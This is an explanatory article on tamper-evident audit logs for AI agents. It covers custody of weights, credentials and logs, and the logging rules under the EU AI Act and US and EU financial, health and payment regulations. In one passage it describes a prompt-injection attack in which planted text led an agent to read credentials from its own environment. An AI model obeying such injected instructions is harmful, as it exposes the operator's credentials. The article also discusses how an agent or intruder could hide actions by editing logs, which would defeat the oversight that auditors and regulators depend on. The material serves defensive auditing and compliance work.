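# Tamper-evident audit logs for AI agents, and custody of model weights and tool credentials

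## Agents, their logs and the parties who hold them

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by calling software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, move money and change database entries. An audit log records those actions so that someone who did not see them can later work out what the agent did and under whose authority.

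Engineers mainly use software logs to find faults. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a design for controlling agents in business use, instead treats an audit record as evidence for an auditor, regulator or investigator, who may read it long after the event and with only partial access to the system. That reader needs to know whether anyone has changed the log and whether anything is missing from it. The answers depend on how engineers built the log and on who controls the log, the passwords the agent used and the model it ran on.

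### A run, step by step

A hypothetical lender uses an agent to handle consumer loan applications. The agent reads each applicant's loan file, queries a credit bureau (a company that collects people's borrowing histories) and emails the decision. It takes 10,000 logged actions a day, about twenty for each of 500 applicants, and nobody at the lender watches the individual steps.

The model at the centre of this takes in text and returns text. It cannot open a file or send an email by itself. For that it needs a harness: the software that runs the agent, passes messages between the model and the tools, and usually writes the log. A run for one applicant goes roughly like this:

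1. The harness sends the model the lender's instructions, the application number and a list of the available tools.
2. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request to an outside program or service. This one names the document store and asks for the applicant's file.
3. The harness carries out the call, adds the file to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
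4. The model asks for a credit report. The lender's software attaches the lender's key for the bureau, and the bureau returns a score and a payment history.
5. The model reaches a decision and drafts an email. The harness passes the email to a mail service and closes the run.

The bureau key in step 4 is a tool credential, meaning a key, password or token that lets an agent use a service. The model does not need to see the key, and giving it access would be risky. *Scaling Managed Agents*, from the AI developer Anthropic, describes an early version of the company's hosted agent service, which kept credentials in the same container (an isolated software environment) as code the model had written. An attacker could get at the credentials by planting instructions in text the model would read (prompt injection) that led it to read its own environment. Anthropic now stores the credentials for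 such tools in a vault. A proxy fetches them and makes the call, so the harness never handles them either. The lender is exposed to the same kind of attack because applicants supply much of each loan file.

### Four places to keep a record

The harness is the obvious place for a log, because nearly everything passes through it. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that most logging methods sit inside the agent's own software. A bureau query logged in the harness comes with its context, such as the run it belonged to and the message that led to it.

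The weakness is that the harness is then the only source of information about its own actions. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model inspect the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and a second model check its verdicts. In all sixteen, only the harness wrote the record. Storing the log elsewhere does not fix this. Anthropic's service stores its log outside the harness so that the log survives a crash, but the harness still writes the entries. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes the log as an append-only list of every model call, tool call and result, which means that software can add entries but not alter earlier ones.

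The model call is another place to keep a record. Whoever hosts the model receives every prompt and returns every reply, and can keep a copy that the lender's staff cannot edit. Dai and colleagues retrieved one model vendor's stored copies of 708 calls and found that every one matched, byte for byte, the copy their own logging proxy had kept outside the harness. These copies show what the model received and answered, but not whether the email to the applicant was sent.

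A company can also route tool calls through a gateway, a server between the agent and its tools that logs each request and may refuse it. According to Wang and colleagues, recording at such a boundary captures activity outside the agent's own software, but somebody has to match each request to the right agent and step. The lender's gateway might record a credit query made at 10:42 with the lender's key, but nothing that links it to one of the day's 500 applications.

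Lastly, the services the agent calls will normally keep logs for their own reasons. The lender cannot rewrite the bureau's log of the enquiry or the mail service's log of the message. Dai and colleagues use the term "second writer" for a party or component outside the harness's control that keeps its own account of the same run. A gateway can be a second writer, but if the lender owns it, it protects against a faulty harness and not against the lender.

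### Integrity, completeness and custody

Suppose the lender refuses an applicant in March and the applicant complains in June. Before anyone investigates, an employee opens the log and changes the bureau's score from 640 to 540, which makes the refusal look justified. A log has integrity if its recorded entries have not changed since the harness wrote them, so this log has lost its integrity. It is tamper-evident if a later reader can detect the change. Tamper evidence does not stop the employee from editing the log or deleting the file.

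Completeness means that the log contains every event it should. Suppose the agent queried the bureau twice and got two different scores, but the harness recorded only the lower one. The log's integrity is intact because nobody has altered it, but it is missing the higher score, which is the applicant's best argument.

Engineers make changes detectable mostly with hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of data. SHA-256, a common standard, yields 64 characters whether the input is one line or a whole year's log. Change 640 to 540 and the fingerprint comes out entirely different, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same one. But anyone can compute a hash. The employee who edits the log can fingerprint the edited version too, and a check will catch the edit only if the old fingerprint is somewhere the employee cannot reach.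 (Many logs also link their entries by hashes into a chain, so that one edit breaks every later link.)

A digital signature also links data to the holder of a key. The signer uses a private key to compute the signature from the data. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed the data and that it has not changed since. But if the lender holds the private key, the lender can sign a false entry as easily as a true one. Dai and colleagues group hash chains and signatures together as seals, and say that a seal protects a record from the moment it is written but does not show whether the harness wrote the truth.

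Custody is actual control over a thing, meaning the power to read, copy, change, release or delete it. It can differ from ownership, since a contract may make the lender the owner of data that another company can erase. Custody matters for security as well as for disputes, because an attacker who takes over an agent that controls its own log can delete the evidence of the break-in. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives this as a reason for tamper-resistant storage, and adds that the cybersecurity centre of NIST, the US standards agency, has called for logs that agent systems cannot tamper with.

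### The parties, and two meanings of "provider"

The model developer trains the model, producing its weights, the very large set of numbers that determines how the model responds. A hosting provider runs the model, or the entire agent, on its computers. The operator is the organisation that uses the agent for its own purposes, in this case the lender. Tool owners, here the bureau and the mail company, run the services that the agent calls. An auditor, who may work for the lender or an outside firm, examines the records, and a regulator supervises the lender and can hold it accountable. One company may fill more than one of these roles, as OpenAI and Anthropic do by both developing and hosting models.

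The word "provider" has several meanings. Cloud companies are called providers, while the documentation of Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, uses "model provider" for the developer. The word is also a legal term in the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A hosting provider does not become an "AI Act provider" just by owning the computers.

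Under the AI Act, the lender could be a provider, a deployer or both. If it buys a finished lending agent, the vendor is the provider and the lender is the deployer. If the lender's own staff build the agent around somebody else's model and put it into service under the lender's name, the lender is both, because "putting into service" covers a system that a company builds for its own use. The term "operator" can also mislead, because the Act uses it for importers and distributors as well as providers and deployers. The European Union's 2026 amendments to the Act did not change the definitions of provider and deployer.

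These labels determine who has which legal duties, and the lender's agent is the kind of system to which those duties apply. In the worked examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services*, a system that scores a person's creditworthiness to support a consumer credit decision is high-risk, but one that only helps applicants complete the form is not. An agent that weighs income and payment history and then issues the decision is clearly closer to the scoring system.

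### Three hosting arrangements

Who holds what depends largely on where the model runs. In the simplest arrangement, the developer hosts the model, the operator sends it text over the internet, and the weights never leave the developer's control. The developer normally keeps the text for a short time. OpenAI retains abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic normally deletes what customers send and receive within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*, with exceptions that include legal requirements and enforcing its usage policy. If an applicant complained in June about a decision made in March, both companies would normally have deleted their copies.

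A developer's model can also run on a third-party cloud. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running other companies' models, AWS copies the model into accounts that its own staff operate. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the developer has no access to those accounts, the logs or customers' prompts. The operator can keep its own log of inputs and outputs, but has to switch logging on. AWS also keeps copies itself for certain models. According to AWS's *Data retention*, it holds prompts and replies for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days and may review them, but does not pass them to Anthropic.

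An operator has to ask who runs the model, because the cloud's brand is not a reliable guide. Claude on Microsoft Foundry runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud, but Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* states that Anthropic operates the model and is the data processor, the company that handles personal data on the customer's behalf. Microsoft itself operates OpenAI's models on Azure (InfoQ, 2026). Google's cloud offers one version of Claude that Anthropic manages and another that Google manages, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

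With open weights, the developer publishes the weights and the operator downloads them and runs the model on its own machines. The operator controls the copy it uses only if it hosts the model itself. A lender that calls OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models through Bedrock, for example, uses a copy that AWS holds. However, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* exempts the gpt-oss models from the storage of flagged traffic that applies to OpenAI's other models.

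| Arrangement | Model weights | Tool credentials | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Developer, which is also the hosting provider | Operator, or the hosting provider's vault if it runs the whole agent | Operator: harness log. Developer: model calls, often for up to 30 days |
| Developer's model on a third-party cloud | Developer, with a copy in accounts that the cloud company runs | Operator | Operator: harness log, plus a log of model calls if switched on. Cloud company: model calls for some models |
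| Open weights run by the operator | Operator, and anyone else who downloads them | Operator | Operator: harness log and model calls |

Tool owners keep their own logs under every arrangement. Running open weights gives the operator the most control but leaves an auditor with the fewest outside sources, because no other company has a copy of the model calls. Dai and colleagues concede that, in their own method, a second record is only a consistency check under the operator's control unless someone else holds a copy.

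The hypothetical lender uses a hosted model and runs the harness on its own servers. The model's developer therefore holds the weights and keeps records of the model calls for a few weeks. The lender holds the credit bureau key, the mail service password and the only full log.

### Why the lender's log matters

A refused applicant sees no part of the run except an email. If the bureau sent the history of someone with the same name, or the agent misread a payslip, the evidence of the mistake is in the tool results and the model's replies. The bureau could confirm what it sent but could not explain how the agent interpreted it.

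An auditor cannot rely on running the case again, because the model may answer the same prompt differently or the developer may have replaced it. So the auditor works from the log, perhaps checking a sample of 200 of a month's 15,000 decisions against the lender's credit policy. If the problem cases were never logged, a sample with no errors is little evidence that the lender followed its policy that month.

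The lender itself needs the log, for example to find out why refusals jumped after a software update or to show that a wrong score came from the bureau. But in a dispute with an applicant, the lender also has the most to gain from a favourable log. The lender wrote the log and stores it, and after about a month there may be nobody else who can contradict its record of the model's part in the decision.

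## What the EU AI Act requires to be logged

The AI Act requires logging only for high-risk AI systems. The provider of such a system must build it so that it can record events automatically. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. These rules would cover the lender's agent, but they do not apply to it yet.

The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them in July 2026, partly because technical standards were late, according to the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as toys. The logging rules in Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) kept their numbers and wording, as shown by the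 marked-up text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Osborne Clarke, 2026).

Under the new Article 111(2) in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules don't apply to a system already in service on the starting date until its design changes significantly. If the lender launched its agent in October 2027, it could run the agent without meeting the logging rules until it made such a change. Agents change often, so the exemption is unlikely to last. Systems intended for public authorities have a fixed deadline of 2 August 2030.

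### When an agent counts as high-risk

The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* treats an agent as an ordinary AI system, typically one that contains a general-purpose model, and describes the Commission's thinking as preliminary. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its intended use, so the same model and harness could be high-risk at a lender but not at a travel agency.

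Annex III lists systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those used to detect fraud (McCann FitzGerald, *Essential Services Spotlight*). On 19 May 2026, after missing a February deadline, the Commission published draft guidelines on applying the list (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). The Commission aims to publish a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company. The final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

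Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the lender's system would still be high-risk if a loan officer approved each decision, because human involvement does not change what the system is for. It would also still be high-risk if the lender split the work between one agent that reads files, another that queries the credit bureau and a third that decides, because the Commission would assess linked agents as a single system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work, but never those that profile people, and using someone's income and payment history to judge whether they can repay a loan is almost certainly profiling.

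A lending agent that assesses only companies is not high-risk, even if it also checks an owner who is backing the company's loan. The law firm William Fry reads the draft as also excluding systems that only set prices. Neither exclusion covers an agent that decides on consumer loans.

Under the draft, the European Commission would treat an all-purpose agent as high-risk if the seller's documents present it as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes such uses. A lender that takes a general-purpose agent that is not high-risk and uses it to judge loan applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 of the AI Act.

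### What Article 12 covers

Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The system must be able to record events that are relevant for three purposes:

- identifying situations in which it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or may have undergone a substantial modification (broadly, an unplanned change that affects its compliance or its intended purpose);
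- helping the AI Act provider monitor the system after its release;
- helping the deployer monitor it in operation.

For the lending agent, the first purpose suggests logging every change of model version and every case where the bureau returned a file that did not match the applicant. The other two suggest logging enough about each decision for someone to notice that, say, refusals of applicants over 60 had doubled in a month. These are inferences, because Article 12 does not mention prompts, tool calls or model versions and gives no list of fields for a lending agent.

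The Act lists minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Such a system must be able to record when each use started and ended, which reference database it searched, the input data that produced a match, and which people verified the result. The Act does not require a lender to build its log template around these four fields.

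Article 12 governs system design, and no article expressly requires deployers to switch logging on. That duty arises indirectly from Article 26, which requires deployers to follow the system's instructions for use and monitor its operation. Article 13 requires those instructions to explain, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. A lender that bought a finished agent and turned off its log would find it hard to show that it had followed the instructions or monitored the agent.

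Other articles depend on the log but don't specify what it must contain. Article 72 requires AI Act providers to monitor their systems after release. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, which could leave companies only three months to use them. Article 73 requires AI Act providers to report serious incidents to the authorities and investigate them. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so an agent could cause one by unlawfully refusing applicants because of their ethnic origin.

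Article 18 of the AI Act requires providers to keep a system's technical documentation for ten years, but the ten-year requirement does not cover its logs. In 2035, an investigator might have the documentation describing how the lender's log was supposed to work but be unable to read the log itself.

### Six months, for logs "under their control"

Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. If a lender refuses an applicant in March and the applicant complains in June, the log should still exist. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs as part of their records under financial services law.

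Six months looks short for credit decisions, because a pattern of discriminatory refusals may take a year or more to show up. A period that suits the purpose could well be longer, but the Act gives no figure for it.

Both retention duties cover only logs "under their control", as does the Article 21 duty on AI Act providers to give authorities access to logs. The Act does not define control. A practical reading is that a company controls a log if it can decide whether to keep, export or delete it. On that reading, the lender controls its logs in rented cloud storage even though another company owns the disks.

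| Log | Who probably controls it | Who must keep it for six months |
|---|---|---|
| Harness log on the lender's servers or in storage it rents | Lender | Lender, as deployer, and also as AI Act provider if it built the agent |
| Log of a finished agent that its vendor hosts | Vendor, and the lender too if it can export or delete entries | Vendor, as AI Act provider, and the lender for whatever it controls |
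| Model developer's copies of the model calls | Model developer | Nobody, if the developer only supplies the model |

The developer's copies are the only record of the model's behaviour that the lender could not have edited, but the Act does not require anyone to keep them. A company that only supplies the model is neither the AI Act provider nor the deployer of the lending system, so neither article obliges it to keep its copies. Both articles allow it to delete them after 30 days, as OpenAI and Anthropic normally do. The lender has no duty to keep them either, because it does not control them.

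Article 25(4) may help a little, because it requires the AI Act provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the AI Act provider needs to comply. The amended version in the Future of Life Institute's text expressly includes suppliers of AI models, and the amendments add fines for breaches. A lender that built its own agent could use the article to ask the developer for longer retention or regular exports. But the article does not mention logs, and the developer could answer that the lender's harness log is enough.

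Articles 19 and 26(6) apply only to logs that the system has generated, which leaves another gap when a log is never created. On Amazon Bedrock, for example, the operator has to turn on its own log of model calls. An operator that leaves the setting off has no such log to keep, and whether it has complied then depends on whether its other logs meet Article 12.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces some of the Act, gained the power in 2026 to order companies to retain data and documents. This power covers only the systems the Office supervises, mainly those where the same company developed both the model and the system. The power does not cover a lending agent that a lender built on someone else's model.

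### Does the Act require tamper-evident logs?

Article 12 does not require tamper-evident logs, though vendors of logging products commonly claim that it does. Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) contain nothing about integrity, hashes, signatures or protection against later changes. The lender could keep its log in an ordinary database that its own staff can edit and still comply with the wording of all three.

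A better argument for tamper-evident logs combines Articles 12, 15 and 73. Article 12 requires a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose, and nobody can reliably trace what an agent did from a log that someone may have rewritten. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance, and an intruder who can edit the log can hide such an attack. Under Article 73, an AI Act provider that has reported a serious incident must investigate it, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. With an agent, the log is often the main evidence of the cause, so this rule is hard to enforce if nobody can tell whether someone has altered the log.

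Each step of this argument falls short, however. Article 15 covers outsiders who exploit a vulnerability. An employee who edits the log is using normal access, so a system could satisfy Article 15 and still let the lender rewrite its own log. Article 73 restricts changes to the AI system after an incident. Even if "system" includes the log, a ban on altering evidence does not require technology that reveals alterations. The legislators also specified what logs must contain for biometric identification, and they did not require tamper evidence even there.

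Under the 2026 amendments, a high-risk system also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, and meets certain conditions in that law. The Cyber Resilience Act requires products to protect the integrity of stored data against changes that the user has not authorised, which again leaves out changes that a company makes to its own log.

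The Act's wording better supports the case against a general requirement for tamper evidence. The vendors' strongest argument is the rule that traceability must be appropriate to the system's purpose. A regulator could decide that an editable log is not appropriate for credit decisions, and the Commission could take the same view in the guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 that it still has to issue. Until then, tamper evidence is a sensible way for a lender to support its compliance with Article 12, but vendors overstate the law when they sell it as a legal requirement.

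### The two logging standards

Technical standards will supply much of the detail that Article 12 lacks. Two are in preparation, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that ISO/IEC 24970 provides the technical foundation and prEN 18229-1 fits it to the AI Act, with an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements.

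ISO/IEC's international standard *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model (a shared structure for the data) for logging events in AI systems. Companies are meant to use it alongside a risk management system. Voting on the draft ran from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026, and by June the standard had reached the final draft stage, according to Smith.

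The European standard is at an earlier stage. CEN, one of the EU's standards bodies, released its draft *AI trustworthiness framework* for comment on 28 May 2026 and plans to publish the standard on 30 May 2027. The public preview includes the definitions and the opening clauses. Its definition of traceability for the purposes of Article 12 is much more concrete than anything in the article itself. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, in enough detail for an authority or the AI Act provider to check that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

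The draft would require providers under the AI Act to choose a level of traceability based on the harm their system could do. If the harm could be irreversible, they would have to keep logs until someone could identify and attribute it, which might take far longer than six months. The draft also treats the absence of an expected change as an event. For the lending agent, an unanswered bureau query could count.

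The public part of the draft is less helpful on tamper evidence. It defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", so it does not treat completeness as a separate property. A later clause is titled "Log protection, life cycle coverage and privacy", but the preview stops before it. The table of contents shows that clause and the rules on storage and retention sharing a single page, so the clause seems unlikely to contain detailed requirements for hash chains, although it could refer readers to ISO/IEC 24970.

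These standards matter legally because they can create a presumption of conformity. If a system conforms to a harmonised standard published in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities presume that it meets the corresponding requirements of the Act (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). A provider may comply in another way, but must then show that its logging is sufficient. An ISO standard gives no presumption until the EU adopts it as a harmonised standard and publishes it in the Official Journal.

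Neither logging standard yet gives companies that follow it a presumption that their logging complies. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by 21 October 2026 only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, had appeared. If prEN 18229-1 keeps to its schedule, companies will have about six months to apply it before the Annex III duties start. If the final version requires tamper evidence, the vendors' claim will be closer to the truth, though tamper-evident logs would still not be compulsory. A company without them would lose the presumption of compliance.

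## Record-keeping rules outside the AI Act

Some older rules are stricter than the AI Act about changes to records. US brokerages, drug makers, businesses that take card payments and EU banks must protect certain records against alteration, and brokerages must be able to restore a record that someone has changed. These rules apply to kinds of records and computer systems, so they cover an AI agent that creates such a record or works in such a system, even though none of them mentions AI agents.

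| Rule, and who must follow it | What they must record | Protection against alteration | How long they must keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 17a-4: US brokerages | Trades, accounts, business communications and other listed records | Prevent all changes, or log every change and be able to restore the original | Three or six years for most records |
| 21 CFR Part 11: companies that keep electronic records for the US drug regulator | Each creation, change or deletion of a record, with the date and time | Changes must not hide earlier entries | As long as the record itself |
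| HIPAA Security Rule: US health providers, insurers and their contractors | Activity in systems that hold electronic patient data | Protect patient data; nothing specific on logs | No stated period for logs |
| PCI DSS Requirement 10: businesses that handle payment card data | Access to card data, administrators' actions, and any pause in logging | Restrict changes, and raise an alert if existing entries change | 12 months |
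| DORA: EU banks, insurers and other financial firms | Logins, system changes, system and network activity | Protect logs against tampering and deletion | A period the firm sets according to purpose and risk |

The hypothetical lender would come under DORA if it were a bank, and under PCI DSS if its agent also took repayments by card. The rules for brokerages and drug makers would not apply to it, but they are a useful comparison because they directly address whether a company may rewrite its own records.

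### Brokerages must be able to restore the original

Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, governs how brokerages keep their records. Brokerages that kept records electronically once had to use write-once storage, which prevents anyone from overwriting or erasing them. The SEC staff's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) explains that brokerages may now use an audit trail instead. The SEC adopted this option in October 2022, partly so that brokerages could keep required records in their ordinary business systems.

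The current wording is in *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations. The audit trail must include every change to a record and every deletion, with the date, the time and, "if applicable", the identity of the individual responsible. It must also contain whatever the brokerage needs to re-create the original record.

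The audit-trail option requires more than tamper evidence. In the lender's case, a hash chain could reveal that someone had altered the entry containing the credit bureau's score, but it could not restore the original 640. A brokerage using that option would have to be able to recover the original score.

The reference to an individual is hard to apply to agents. If an agent corrects a customer's record through an employee's login, the trail may name an employee who knew nothing about the change. If the agent has its own login, there may be no individual to name. The brokerage must also keep any other information needed to show that the record is authentic. For a change made by an agent, that could well include which agent made it and in which run.

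Under the same rule, the system must automatically verify that it stores records completely and accurately. If 50 of the day's entries were missing, this check would detect the loss only if the harness had sent them to the archive.

Brokerages must keep their main ledgers of trades and accounts for at least six years, and order records and business communications for at least three. All of these records must be easily accessible for the first two years. The three-year period is six times the AI Act's minimum of six months.

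Before the 2022 amendments, a brokerage that kept electronic records had to engage a third party that could download them and had promised to help regulators do the same. The amendments also let a senior executive of the brokerage make that promise instead. A brokerage can therefore keep the audit trail on its own systems and rely on its own executive to produce it for an examiner.

When another company holds a brokerage's records, Rule 17a-4 requires that company to file a written undertaking with the SEC, acknowledging that the records belong to the brokerage and agreeing to surrender them promptly and let the SEC examine them. A cloud company may instead file a narrower undertaking, promising not to obstruct access, but only if the brokerage can reach its records without the cloud company's help. According to the SEC, the cloud company cannot use the narrower version if the brokerage must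 first ask it to transfer copies of the records or decrypt them.

This could affect brokerages that use hosted agents. If the only copy of a required record is in a hosting provider's log, and the provider releases logs on request, the provider would have to file the fuller undertaking, which it may not have expected when it sold the brokerage an AI service. The brokerage would remain responsible for the records whatever its contract with the provider said.

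### Drug records, health data, card payments and banks

Part 11 of the US Food and Drug Administration's regulations covers electronic records. eCFR's *Controls for closed systems* contains the main requirements for systems where the people responsible for the records control access. Companies must use secure, computer-generated audit trails that "independently record" when users create, modify or delete records, and changes must not obscure earlier entries. If a drug maker's agent corrects a temperature in the manufacturing record of a batch of tablets, the old temperature must remain readable. The company must keep the audit trail for at least as long as the record, which for a batch record generally means at least a year after the batch expires.

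Part 11 also comes close to requiring tamper evidence, because companies must validate that their systems can "discern invalid or altered records". The word "independently" may matter even more for agents, because a record of an agent's edits is hard to call independent if only the agent's own harness writes it. An audit trail generated by the manufacturing database fits the wording better, since the database records each edit regardless of what the harness logs.

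The US rules on health data are much vaguer. eCFR's *Technical safeguards* requires health providers, insurers and the contractors that handle patient data for them to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems containing electronic patient data (GPO, 2020). The rule does not specify which events to log or how long to keep the log, according to d3rx's reference page *HIPAA Audit Controls Standard (45 CFR 164.312(b))*. HIPAA does require organisations to keep certain documentation, such as security policies, for six years, but it is unclear whether that includes routine logs.

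A separate HIPAA clause protects patient data from "improper alteration or destruction." It does not mention logs, but an agent's log often contains the full result of each tool call. If a hospital's agent reads patient files and the harness saves what it read, the log contains patient data, and the hospital has to protect that part of the log too.

PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, is far more specific. Card companies and banks impose it through contracts, though it is not a law. Under Requirement 10, a business must log each user's access to card data, everything administrators do, changes to login credentials, and any stopping or pausing of the log. It must restrict who can modify the logs and, to make tampering evident, use software that raises an alert when existing entries change. The business must keep a year of logs, with the latest three months immediately available.

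In *AI principles securing the use of AI in payment environments*, the PCI Security Standards Council, which maintains the standard, advises companies to deploy AI so that they can log and monitor its actions and hold a human responsible for them. That would be difficult if an agent used a shared administrator account, because the log could show that the account had opened a card record but not whether a person or the agent was using it.

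DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies since January 2025. Its technical rules, in Commission Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, require these companies to log events such as logins, changes to systems and network activity. They must protect the logs against tampering, deletion and unauthorised access, and be able to detect when the logging system fails. Each company sets its own retention period, taking into account its reasons for logging an event and its risk assessment.

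If the lender is a bank, DORA fills part of the gap in the AI Act. Unlike the Act's logging duties, DORA already applies, whether or not an agent is high-risk. But its logging rules are about the security of computer systems, so a bank could follow them by recording that the agent's account had opened an applicant's file, without recording how the model interpreted the file. The rules also don't require the bank to prove to an outsider that its own administrators haven't altered the log.

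DORA also requires a bank's contracts with hosting providers to ensure that the bank can recover its data in an accessible format if the provider becomes insolvent or the contract ends. A bank that relies on a hosted agent platform would need to check that this clause covers the agent's logs as well as customer data.

### What regulators have said about agents

In December 2025, FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, published its *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) with a new section on generative AI that includes a passage on agents. FINRA warned that complicated, multi-step reasoning can make an agent's results hard to trace. It suggested that brokerages using generative AI might store prompts and outputs and track which model version they used and when. For agents, it suggested considering "how to track agent actions and decisions".

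None of this was mandatory. Ruppert, a senior FINRA executive, later described in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* six kinds of agent that brokerages were beginning to explore, including some that execute trades. Ruppert added that the article created no new requirements and that existing rules still applied.

FINRA published its report for 2027 on 7 December 2026. In *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, Almazora (2026) reported that FINRA's suggested practices include detailed activity logs for agents and clear authority to shut them down. FINRA also suggested keeping agents away from systems for trading, payments and changing customer accounts. A quarter of its member firms had told FINRA they used generative AI, twice the share a year earlier.

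If a brokerage follows the suggestion to keep agents out of trading systems, its agents would create few of the trading records that Rule 17a-4 covers, although they could still write emails to customers. A brokerage that lets an agent trade has more records to keep, and it would be wise to expect questions about how it can trace each order, given FINRA's concern about agents' "limited auditability".

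In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper for a project on identifying AI agents and controlling what they may do. The paper covers linking actions to the agent that took them, and the centre asked for views on how agents could log their actions in a tamper-proof way. The paper imposes no duties, but it could influence later NIST guidance, which many companies follow voluntarily and their customers sometimes write into contracts.

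Singapore has also chosen voluntary guidance. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for agents in January 2026, which recommends giving agents identities that an organisation can tie to a responsible person or department. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of an international meeting that Singapore organised in May, lists traceable identity and auditability among ten principles for managing agents' risks. It adds that the evidence and tools behind these principles vary a great deal in maturity. The Consensus is a scientific document, so a company in Singapore would look to the Authority's framework for the government's advice.

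### When an agent's activity becomes a record

Rule 17a-4 sets strict requirements, but only for certain kinds of records. The SEC and FINRA have not set retention rules specifically for AI, according to PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026). Securities lawyers, compliance executives and technology vendors on a July 2026 panel said that existing duties generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work.

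Under that principle, if an agent places an order to buy shares, the brokerage needs the same order record that it would need from a human trader. It is much less clear whether the brokerage must also keep the prompts, model replies and tool calls that led to the order. A brokerage does not have to write down everything a trader thinks before buying, but an agent's intermediate steps already exist as text, and Rule 17a-4 covers internal communications about the brokerage's business as well as messages to customers.

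Much therefore depends on whether an exchange with an AI system is a communication. An employee's question to a chatbot might be closer to a web search or a private note. But if the employee instructs an agent to move a customer's savings into bonds, the instruction looks a lot like a message to a colleague. If that agent then passes part of the job to a second agent, the message between them is harder to classify because no person sent or received it.

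In *AI compliance*, Diana, Craparo and colleagues (2026) discuss record-keeping for AI on a law firm's podcast. Craparo says "it depends" whether an AI output is a record. An output that serves as evidence of a compliance check may be one, while a draft that an employee edits and saves elsewhere may not be. The clearest case for retention is a chatbot's conversations with the public, because FINRA treats them as communications. The lawyers see no comparably clear guidance for internal chatbots and agents.

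Diana thinks most financial companies are accepting more risk than usual because their legal departments do not want to block AI. Some keep employees' exchanges with Microsoft's Copilot assistant for longer in Microsoft's ordinary storage, without moving them to a write-once archive. This preserves the exchanges in case a regulator asks for them. But if the regulator decides they were required records, ordinary storage would be enough only if it met the audit-trail option in Rule 17a-4.

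Another law firm is more cautious about agents that act. Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA's 2026 oversight report signals a supervisory reckoning for autonomous AI* gives the example of an AI system that responds to a security threat by itself. The firm advises brokerages to log and supervise such a system's actions and keep them reversible, because the response could otherwise create a record-keeping problem of its own. This goes further than FINRA's 2026 report, in which FINRA only asks brokerages to consider how to track agents.

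The case for retention is strongest for tool calls that place an order, change an account or send a message to a customer, because Rule 17a-4 already covers the results and the tool call may be the best evidence of who or what produced them. The case for keeping a model's discarded drafts is weaker. A brokerage that keeps everything doesn't have to decide which records to keep, but it has to store and protect far more customer data.

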